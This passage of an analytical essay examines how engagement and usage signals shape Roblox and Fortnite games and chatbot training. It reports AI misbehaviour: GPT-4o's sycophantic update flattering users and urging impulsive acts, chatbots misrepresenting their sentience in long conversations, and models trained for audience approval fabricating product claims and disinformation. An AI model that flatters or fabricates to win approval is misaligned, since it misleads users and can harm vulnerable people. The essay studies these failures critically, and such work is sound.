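| Playing with friends | Days of planned play together | – | Invitations and parties | – |
| Spending | Robux spent in the game, and days of spending | Only recent spenders count | Not on the published list | Only past buyers count; play within a week of spending earns extra |
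| New or returning users | – | 35% of their first $100 | Not on the published list | 75% of what they add to the pool for six months |

Epic's pool works like the roulette wheel in Galactic Arms Race, because when one island's share grows, the other islands' shares shrink. Suppose the pool is $1 million, playtime is the only metric, and an island has 1% of the playtime, so it earns $10,000. If it doubles its playtime while the others stay the same, it will have 2/101 of the new total and earn about $19,800, and every other island's pay will fall by about 1%.

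In both systems, players who don't pay don't directly affect what developers earn. Roblox had 27 million paying users a month in the second quarter of 2026 and 123 million daily users, so most players' time earned developers nothing under the daily rule. Epic adopted the same restriction in November 2025. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developers Will Soon Be Able to Sell In-Game Items* (2025) gives fraud as the reason. This is credible because Epic has sued two island makers it accuses of inflating their numbers with bots. But the rule also makes the pay formula favour the tastes of people with money to spend.

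### From seven days to 28

Roblox's ranking of games had relied on what players did in the first seven days, but in 2026 it began to follow them for 28 days. Roblox's *Optimizing Discovery* (2026) explains that overvaluing short-term engagement could favour games that attracted players with exciting thumbnails but offered little lasting value.

Such a change can reverse a ranking even if players behave exactly as before. Suppose people play game A on three days in the first week and never again, and game B on two days in the first week and four more days over the next three weeks. Game A ranks higher after a week, by three days to two, but game B ranks higher after 28 days, by six to three.

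Returning to a game weeks later is better evidence that a player values it than clicking on its picture is, but players can also return out of habit or to avoid missing a daily reward. Roblox judged the new ranking a success because it raised daily users and engagement in testing, so the company was still optimising for engagement, but over a longer period.

Roblox's bookings, roughly the value of what players bought, grew by 8% in the second quarter, at the low end of the company's forecast. Roblox (2026) told shareholders that the main cause was players moving from the viral games of 2025 to games that earned less per hour, and that the new ranking had made this worse because it favoured games that retain players "at the expense of near term monetization". In the third quarter, bookings were 12% lower than a year earlier.

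Between those two reports, Roblox told developers that it planned to give spending more weight. Ciancutti, the company's chief growth officer, wrote in *Boost Your Discovery by Building Games People Want to Play* that games strong in both retention and monetization might get wider distribution, while games strong in only one might lose some. Ciancutti presented the plan as a response to developers' feedback, and some developers had asked for it. Others called it damage control after the fall in the share price, and the timing fits both explanations.

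### Copying what works

Mobilegamer.biz credits Roblox's rapid growth in 2025 to two games: *Grow a Garden*, in which players raise and sell crops, and *Steal a Brainrot*, in which they collect absurd characters from internet memes and steal them from one another. In the third quarter of that year, Roblox's bookings rose 70% and its daily users passed 150 million, according to its *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025).

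Games with similar names followed. By January 2026, *Steal the Brainrot* was one of the biggest games by outside developers on Fortnite. On Roblox, *Grow a Garden 2* quickly rose to the top after its release in the second quarter of 2026, and *Break and Steal an Egg* was a hit in the third. The names suggest that developers saw value in keeping a successful formula and changing the details. They don't show who had permission or how closely the games resemble one another, and a sequel may come from the original team.

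Human developers have a big advantage over random mutation, because they can try to work out why a game succeeded and can combine the theft from one game with the farming from another. But they may misunderstand the cause. If developers credit the memes when players came for the stealing, they will fill the platform with memes. A Petalz flower's menu lists the players who contributed to it, but neither Roblox's nor Fortnite's pay formula gives anything to a developer whose idea someone else has copied.

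Both companies discourage the closest copies. Roblox recommends games less often if their files, titles and images closely resemble those of existing games, and it advises developers who follow a trend to add ideas of their own. Epic warns developers before publication if an island's title or images are too similar to another's. In March 2026 it also banned copying other developers' islands and publishing several copies of one's own to gain visibility, according to Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026). Developers may still reuse code and game systems.

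These rules effectively set a minimum size for a mutation. That is probably sensible, since a ban on borrowing game mechanics would also have prevented most good games. But developers who just want to profit from a trend only need to change enough to pass the checks.

AI tools make such changes cheaper. Roblox's Build tool, which the company announced in July 2026, turns written prompts into a playable game. By the end of October, Mobilegamer.biz reported, 500,000 people in four countries had tried it and published more than 70,000 games. Two of the third quarter's hits, *Break and Steal an Egg* and *Huss Valley*, were almost entirely the work of AI. In a Roblox survey of several thousand developers who use AI, 95% said it helped them release games or updates sooner. (Developers who had tried AI and given up on it were not in the survey.)

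Fortnite is moving the same way. On December 5, Epic Games' *44.00 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* (2026) announced tools that generate 3D objects and let AI coding agents work inside the island editor. Some players dislike this direction. GAMINGbible's *Fortnite gamers cancel Crew subscriptions en masse* (2026) reported a backlash in October and described one fan who publicly cancelled their subscription.

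These figures don't show how many of the new games are imitations. Faster production very likely means faster copying too, because an imitator who needs a week instead of three months can release a game while the original is still growing. The same tools could help someone build an unusual game that no studio would fund. Which use is more common will depend partly on what the ranking rewards.

Roblox also plans an "Experiment Agent" that will recommend A/B tests to improve engagement, retention and monetization. If developers routinely accept its suggestions, Roblox games will evolve more like the pages in Ascend, with a program proposing variations and players' behaviour determining which are kept.

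### Islands built for waiting

The clearest cases of developers designing for the metric come from Fortnite's idle games, in which players keep making progress while doing little or nothing. In 2023 Epic began paying developers partly for the time people spend on their islands (GamesIndustry.biz, *Epic tweaks engagement payout metrics in Fortnite*). By September 2025, developers had received $722 million for 11.2 billion hours of play, or about 6 cents an hour on average. A developer with thousands of players therefore had a good reason to keep them logged in, whether or not they were actively playing.

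Players also had their own reason to run up an island's playtime, because they collect experience points (XP) toward rewards elsewhere in Fortnite. According to Epic Games' *How does XP calibration work in Fortnite Creative?*, a new island at first awards XP only for time spent there, then shifts toward rewarding achievements as Epic collects more data. Someone could therefore leave a character standing on a dull island overnight for the XP, which would raise the island's playtime.

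In January 2025 Epic announced that it would remove island titles and images that advertised "XP" or "AFK" ("away from keyboard"). Sportskeeda's *AFK, XP, Coin farm, Coin slide, and images of Fortnite coins* reported that developers who didn't comply risked losing income, islands or accounts. The rule made idle islands harder to advertise but did not change the incentive to build them. That spring, Epic also began disconnecting players after 15 minutes of inactivity, a limit it soon extended to 30 minutes.

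The developers of *Pet Heroes Adventure* objected in Team Shock Maps' *Feedback on 15-Minute AFK Disconnection in UEFN* (2025), a discussion on Epic's forum. They argued that slow, passive progress was the core of their game, not a trick, and that the players most affected were loyal ones who had completed the main content. They reported a retention rate of 43.49% on May 1, 2025. Another participant said that Epic had built a system around engagement and was now discouraging "the most effective forms of engagement".

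Some players agreed with them. One, who worked from home and liked to check on a game every half hour or so, said that having to avoid disconnection turned the game into work. That player would probably endorse more idle games, so it would be wrong to treat all idle time as a false signal.

But a game can give such a player the same pleasure without staying open. When the player returns, it can calculate how long they were away and award the crops or coins they would have earned. A developer in *Feedback on 15-Minute AFK Disconnection in UEFN* wrote that they had wanted to do this on an earlier project, but the idea was turned down because offline players produce no playtime and so bring in little revenue. By this one person's account, a feature players usually like was rejected because of the playtime metric.

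Others in the discussion complained that padded islands raised the average playtime in Fortnite's listings and left new games unable to compete. One warned that a player could defeat the timer by putting a rubber band around the controller. Idle islands survived, and FRVR's player guide *Fortnite Chapter 7 Season 3 XP Maps* (2026) still listed codes for them in July 2026.

### Prize wheels and young players

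When Epic introduced its shared pool in 2023, PC Gamer said in a headline that there was no longer any need for "cunning monetization loops". On January 9, 2026, Epic also began letting developers sell items on their own islands. Developers keep the full value of these sales, after store fees, until the end of January 2027, and half after that.

Within days, *Steal the Brainrot* was selling spins of a prize wheel, which PC Gamer's *Fortnite bans paid prize wheels in third-party games* called gambling. GamesRadar+ reported that the game also sold a bundle of random items for at least $37, and quoted a player who feared that children would "mindlessly spend" on a chance at something better. From January 20, Epic banned payments that affect prize wheels, though its rules still allowed other paid random items. Epic told Insider Gaming that its rules prohibit gambling content. Parents can block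 purchases of random items, according to Mein-MMO's *Game mode in Fortnite is popular among kids*.

The episode shows that developers respond quickly to a new way to earn money, and that the company running a platform can respond just as quickly when it wants to. It leaves open how much children spent and whether they were harmed.

Children are a large part of Roblox's audience too. Of the users whose age Roblox had checked by the end of June 2026, 35% were under 13 and another 38% were 13 to 17. Fortune (2024) recounted a Bloomberg investigation in which former safety employees said the company put user growth ahead of child safety. Roblox has since introduced age checks for chat and restricted accounts for children, and Mobilegamer.biz reports that its safety measures have reduced engagement. This is some evidence that the company will now accept slower growth for safety, but little evidence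 about whether the former employees were right.

Usage also partly determines which games are available on the restricted accounts. A game must attract enough "highly engaged" players over 60 days, and Roblox lowered the number required from 100 to 25 in July 2026, according to its *Weekly Recap*. This requirement may keep out games that nobody has properly tried. But high engagement is weak evidence that a game is good for children, because features such as prize wheels can also produce it.

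### Many players, few signals

Roblox reports that its ten most popular games accounted for about 20% of playing time in the second quarter of 2026, down from 30% three years earlier. Playing time is therefore spread more widely, but not necessarily over more varied games. If ten imitations each took a tenth of a hit's players, the top ten's share would fall while people kept playing much the same game. Measuring variety would require comparing the games' rules.

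Developers disagree about what has happened. Several complained under Ciancutti's post that the same few games filled every part of the site. Another said they had played more games from outside their usual genre in recent months than they had in many years.

The developer of *Empire Clash*, a complicated historical game, said that averages put it at a disadvantage because most people who try it leave early, while those who like it stay for a long time and spend a lot. Suppose 90 of 100 new players leave after two minutes and ten play for an hour. The average is 7.8 minutes, so on this measure the game ranks below one that everybody plays for 15 minutes, even if those ten people prefer it to any other game. Roblox personalises its rankings, which should help if its program can identify those ten in advance. The developer reported losing almost half of the game's home-page recommendations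 from late February 2026 and blamed the new ranking, but Roblox says it started introducing that ranking in April, so the cause is uncertain.

Niche tastes did better in Galactic Arms Race, which bred new guns from existing ones roughly in proportion to how much players used them. Roblox works on a far larger scale. In the *Earnings call transcript* (2025) for the third quarter, Roblox's chief executive, David Baszucki, said that seven games had each passed 10 million daily users at some point. With so many players, Roblox can measure what it has chosen to measure very precisely, but the players have no say in that choice.

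Roblox players can mark a game as "Not Interested". In a reply to Roblox's *Recommended For You Algorithm Improvements That Better Value Long-Term Retention*, someone who had used the platform for nearly 18 years wrote that they had never played a "brainrot" game and had marked every one as "Not Interested", but still kept seeing them on the home page. One user's experience can't show how well the button usually works. However, the button is not among the eight signals in Roblox's guide.

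## Chatbots trained on signals of use

The rankings on Roblox and Fortnite select among finished games. A chatbot writes a new reply to every message, so selection changes its manner, including how warm it is, how often it asks a question back, and whether it tells people they are wrong. Its developers can record whether people keep talking, come back the next day, click thumbs up or thumbs down, or complain, and then train the chatbot to behave in ways that improve these measures.

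### Four replies and a guess about the user

Chai is an app in which people talk to bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early attempt to make those bots more engaging. Their chatbot was GPT-J 6B, a small language model they had fine-tuned on novels. They added a reward model, which takes a reply and the conversation before it and predicts whether the user will find the reply engaging.

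The reward model learned from labels based on users' behavior. The simplest label counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message after it. A conversation with 20 replies therefore supplies 19 good examples and one bad one, the last, although the user may have stopped for a reason unrelated to that reply. A second label counted a reply as good if the user didn't press the button that requests a different one. A third came from users' ratings, as Chai asked them to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

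For each user message, the chatbot generates four possible replies, and the user sees the one with the highest score predicted by a reward model. This is selection among variants, as in an evolutionary algorithm, but the selected reply has no descendants, because the same chatbot generates the next four replies without having been changed. Irvine and colleagues planned to add inheritance later by alternately retraining the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

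They tested three reward models for 30 days on separate groups of new users. The table gives the change relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies retried | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
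| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are large effects for a program that only chooses among four replies. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would raise that to about 130. The label that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back. The difference in retention between the first two rows is about twice its margin of error, so it is probably real, but the third row's lead over the second could be chance. Keeping people talking evidently takes different skills from bringing them back, so a company that counted only messages would have picked the wrong reward model even for its own purposes.

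The explicit ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, which left little to learn from, and reward models based on these ratings lengthened conversations by only 1% to 10%.

Every outcome Irvine and colleagues report is a form of engagement. They assume that people talk longer and return more often when they find the replies captivating, and they don't report asking anyone whether the time was well spent. They also don't describe how the selected replies differed from the rejected ones. The selected replies may have been funnier, more flirtatious, or more likely to end on a question.

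*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations between chatbots and people who often used them heavily, some exchanging tens of thousands of messages within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. People who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages, so the study doesn't show that the messages caused the extra length. But a reward model that learns from continued conversation would give them high scores either way.

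### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

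A small change of weight can be enough. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs count for 30% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model toward flattery. (OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.)

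A thumb is an explicit rating, given by someone who knows they are judging the reply, so this failure didn't come from a program misreading what people did for other reasons. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-4o had earlier learned from another explicit signal, the choices users made when ChatGPT showed them two responses side by side, millions of times a day. Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. One weakness of both signals is that people judge a single reply, and someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may still not want a chatbot that calls every plan brilliant.

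Implicit signals came in later, when OpenAI chose which version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. OpenAI then tried the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety on samples of users, much as Ascend had tried out web pages on visitors. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

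The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured flattery, so the company had to weigh the team's impression against good test results, and it chose to rely on the results. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking a release because of such impressions, even when the user tests look good.

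Many users objected loudly, within days, to what their own ratings had produced, but the loudest users may not be typical, and the people in the trial had liked HH. Some people remained devoted to GPT-4o's warmth. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI prepared to retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, and some said that the newer models' affection was perfunctory. These people were using a different version from HH, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates sycophantic, which included the version the company went back to.

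That version remained the default for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. The cases show how serious such a crisis can be for someone who is already unwell, and that person's daily return would have counted in the model's favour. Cases collected by reporters can't show how often this happens or how much the flattery contributed, and HH itself was available for only a few days.

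OpenAI first responded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* said that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is a sensible improvement on counting minutes, but HH had won on daily returns too. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

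### Hearts and farewells

Meta ran into a smaller version of the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart emoji, and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. They call hearts implicit feedback, although a heart is a deliberate response to a reply. Many people probably mean it as a friendly gesture to the chatbot rather than a vote on how it should behave.

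In live tests, a chatbot trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them, and one with a larger weight received 28% more and became bubblier in tone. Helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat, partly because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. When the team pushed the training too far, the chatbot began closing with "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. Chai's continuation label would have penalised that habit. The two signals can therefore reward opposite behaviour, and neither measures whether the user had finished.

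Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. A new user whose share of hearted replies was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But only about 0.1% of all replies get a heart, and a 28% increase raises that to roughly 0.13%. At the published rate, this would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%, even if hearts caused people to return. The bubblier chatbot clearly got more hearts, but this is almost no evidence that it gave people a better reason to come back.

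By 2026 Meta was combining such signals with extensive paid human judgment. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Here the winners do have descendants, because each version's conversations help to train the next. The main reward comes from trained annotators, who rank replies by how engaging they are. The researchers tried several usage signals, found them noisy, and used only two to help select training examples: a thumbs-up and whether the user continues within ten minutes. They also limit each character to 3% of the sampled conversations, however popular it is, much as Galactic Arms Race caps a gun's fitness.

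Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people chatted and 19.4% in how much they chatted. People used the other version, version 12, slightly less. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Training had led to replies that the first reward model overrated, and one sign of this was a surge in emoji. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

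The chatbot also improved in ways that users would probably endorse. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and over the whole project needless refusals in user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. Nie and colleagues conclude that engagement and following instructions need not conflict. That seems right, but annotators were also marking violations and rewriting bad replies, so the improvement is weak evidence of what usage signals can do alone. The gains came with a loss in mathematical ability. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68% for Meta's general-purpose model of the same size.

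Return visits may be a better guide when the product is meant to treat something. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a training method for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. The method combines the predicted chance that a user will return with signals related to the user's welfare, which limit how the chatbot may raise that chance. People who use Ash more show larger improvements on a standard depression questionnaire. This could be because the conversations help, or because people who are recovering find it easier to keep using it. The experiments don't show which, because they use simulated users to continue 1,500 real conversation openings and then predict whether each user would return.

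### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience's approval makes a language model less truthful. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story, and an audience chose between them. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini played all 20 members of the audience, each with a different biography. The model then trained on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of each message.

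El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained original on new material. Another OpenAI model checked the messages for false or misleading content. These are the results for the second version of the training.

| Task | Model | Share of contests won | Kind of falsehood | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
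| | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In a pitch for a watch case, a model said that the case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, a model raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, by about a tenth.

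The paper's most quoted figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is in the fifth row of the table and starts from a low rate. In the sixth row, the rate fell by more than a quarter. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more successful, so the falsehoods there can't have been a trade-off for success. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

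A simulated audience is useful for showing that a training procedure can produce a fault its designers didn't ask for. Researchers can hold everything else constant, repeat the run and check every message without misleading real voters. But to show that the audience's choices caused the fault, they would also need models trained on randomly picked messages, because further training can change a model's accuracy whichever messages it learns from. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones.

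Simulation is much weaker evidence of how real people would respond. The simulated audience only reads two texts and picks one, so it can't return a watch case that turns out to be made of the wrong material or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. A simulated audience may also favour text that resembles its own style. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) found that simulators trained on records of real conversations behaved more realistically than ones that were only instructed to act like a user. El and Zou's simulated audience relied on such instructions.

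In the one test with human judges, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is very close to the simulated result, so the gain in appeal was real. Only about one pitch in 40 misrepresented its product, so most of the gain must have come from the other pitches, and the result doesn't show that people were choosing the falsehoods.

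### Learning from complaints

When a user writes "I said yes or no only", the chatbot's developers learn what was wrong with its reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on such follow-up messages without ratings or a reward model. The method gives the model the original request together with the user's later message, and measures how much the later message changes the probability of each word in the model's first reply. The training signal for each word is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

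Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user complains about the elaboration. The model gave the comma after "Yes", which leads into the elaboration, a probability of 0.6 before seeing the complaint and 0.1 after. The signal is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes the comma less likely the next time someone asks for a plain yes or no. A word whose probability rises gets a positive signal. If the user's next message changes the subject instead, the probabilities should barely move, and the model should learn very little from it.

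The team trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Qwen3-8B's score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and it also improved in creative writing, general knowledge and harder technical questions. The smaller Qwen3-4B made the largest single gain, from 37.9% to 46.1% on a general test of response quality, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Most of the gains are modest, but they are good evidence that ordinary use contains information that makes a chatbot more useful, and they appear on tests that don't measure how long people talk.

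Users' complaints can also be used to test a chatbot. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (May 2026) reported that a new default model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Users found the mistakes, but success was measured by accuracy rather than by whether they liked the new answers.

Corrections can mislead a model too. A user may insist that a right answer is wrong, and a model that learns to give way is learning to flatter. Even a fair complaint may apply only to the case at hand. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) argues that one message can imply several changes, each suited to different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. If someone asks for a shorter e-mail to their landlord, the model might reasonably learn to write shorter e-mails for that person, or shorter e-mails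 to landlords, but it shouldn't learn to give everyone shorter answers about medicine.

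## Why people's use of something can differ from what they value

The argument for letting usage steer a creative search rests on four claims. People use what they prefer. They would still endorse what they prefer if they saw the effects of choosing it. Copying items in proportion to their use keeps the search going in the direction people chose. And because usage signals take no extra effort to give, millions of people can take part, including those who would never fill in a questionnaire. Each claim is true some of the time, but the argument holds only if all four are true together and stay true over many generations of content.

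### What a count of use measures

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a program that recommended television shows based on records of what people had watched. The paper notes that these records don't always show what people like. A television may be on while the viewer is asleep, or someone may watch a show only because it follows another on the same channel. Unlike ratings, the records also don't show what people dislike, because they contain only what people watched. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it, but they may also have been out when it aired or never have heard of it.

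The amount of use can also mislead. A person may watch their favourite film once and a series they quite like every week. Hu and colleagues conclude that more viewings give more confidence that a person likes something, but don't indicate that they like it more. Their reasoning is that one viewing could be an accident, while ten probably aren't.

Their program represents preference and confidence as separate numbers. It sets the preference to 1 if the person has watched any of the show and to 0 if they haven't. It sets the confidence to 1 + 40r, where r is the number of full viewings, so the confidence is 1 for a show the person never watched, 41 for one they watched once and 401 for one they watched ten times. When the program learns to predict preferences, it multiplies each squared error by the confidence. The film and the series both count as liked, but the series has a higher confidence.

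Galactic Arms Race treats the same kind of number as a measure of how strongly players prefer a gun. A gun with ten times the fitness of another is ten times as likely to be the next parent. But by Hu and colleagues' reasoning, the higher fitness is only stronger evidence that somebody likes the gun, and doesn't show how much they like it.

Missing dislikes are much less of a problem in a game that offers a few visible alternatives. A television viewer knows about few of the thousands of shows available, so not watching one may not mean disliking it. In the game, a player has three guns in hand and can fire any of them at any moment. The player has also previewed the guns left floating in space, so leaving one behind is evidence against it.

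Differences in exposure are harder to correct for once items spread through a large community. If 1,000 people see one flower and 50 buy it, while 40 people see another and 10 buy it, the first sells five times as many, but people who saw the second were five times as likely to buy it (25% against 5%). Roblox partly allows for this by measuring how often people play a game after seeing it recommended. But such a rate also depends on who sees the game, so if a program shows each game to the people most likely to enjoy it, most games will have high rates.

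### Using something because everyone else does

People may also use a thing because they have to, or because life is worse without it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students what TikTok and Instagram were worth to them. On average, students who used TikTok wanted $55 to give it up for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would draw a random sum and offer it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept it.

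They also asked what students would pay, or want to be paid, if all the participants at their university, including themselves, gave up the app for four weeks. TikTok users would pay an average of $24 for this. Instagram users wanted $47 to leave on their own but would pay $6 for everyone to leave together. Among users who wanted the whole group to stop, the most common main reason for continuing was fear of missing out, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Only 5% of the students wanted a world without the navigation app Maps, so they weren't simply complaining about their phones.

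There are reasons to be cautious about the exact sums. About 60% of TikTok users were willing to pay for the four-week break, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, so many people may want a month off without wanting the app to disappear. College students also have unusually close-knit social lives, so the pressure to join in may be weaker in other groups.

These students did prefer to use TikTok, given that their friends were on it. The study is also about a whole app, so it doesn't show that people watch videos they dislike once they are there. But a usage signal only records a choice made in particular circumstances, and selection changes those circumstances. If most players on a server carry guns that can get around walls, someone who loves wall guns may have to put theirs away, and the gun's fitness will fall. Roblox counts planned play with friends in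 a game's favour, although some of those friends may have come along to avoid being left out. The problem is much smaller in Petalz, because one player's flower doesn't make another's useless.

### Wanting one more

People sometimes do things they would rather not do, even when nothing outside them forces the choice. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. Refilling a salad bowl would have been fine, but some of the guests who ate the chips may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

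Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. One is impulsive and goes on to the next item whenever the current item is tempting enough. The other thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all, and when to leave if the impulsive one has lost interest. The model treats the forward-looking one's judgment as what the user actually wants.

Four numbers determine what happens. Each item has an average value v for as long as the user is still interested. W is what the user could have gained by doing something else in that time. After each item, there is a probability q that the user wants more. There is also a probability p that an item triggers the impulse to continue regardless, a property Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. On average, a visit consists of 1/(1 − q) items that the user wants, followed by p/(1 − p) items that they don't. A wanted item brings a net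 gain of v − W, and an unwanted one costs W, so

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The following table sets v at 2 and W at 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

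Starting from the first row, a platform can double the length of the average visit to 10 items in two ways. It can make its content very moreish, which makes the visit worthless, or make the content interesting for longer, which doubles the visit's value. A designer who looks only at average length can't tell which has happened. If the content becomes any more moreish than in the third row, a visit will do the user more harm than good, and the forward-looking decision-maker will stop visiting. The designer would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero.

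Moreishness isn't always bad, because the things that make content tempting can also make it better. If v = 2 + p in this example, visits at first become both longer and more valuable as p rises. The value of a visit peaks at about 6.5, when people view an average of 6.2 items, then falls to zero when they view about 14.5. A program that selects for longer visits would help users until the average reached 6.2 items and hurt them after that.

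The best defence of usage signals comes from the same model. When p is zero, longer use does mean more value, and p may be close to zero for plenty of content. The forward-looking decision-maker controls whether to visit, so coming back is better evidence of value than staying on. This supports Roblox's decision to follow players for 28 days. However, a return visit shows only that the user expects to gain something, so in this model people would come back to the content worth 4 just as they would to the content worth 10.

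People sometimes regret their self-control as well, so one could also question why the forward-looking decision-maker's judgment should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt its perspective as a modeling assumption. It is hard to ask whether people would endorse a result after seeing what caused it without giving some preference to their reflective judgment.

### What people say about their feeds

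*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the team recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). Twitter then ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each person, and the team also obtained the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together. For each tweet they judged the writer's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

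The table shows how the tweets chosen by the ranking differed from the latest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers for the latest tweets varied.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking also selected political tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site. So the ranking increased use even though it chose political tweets that people wanted less.

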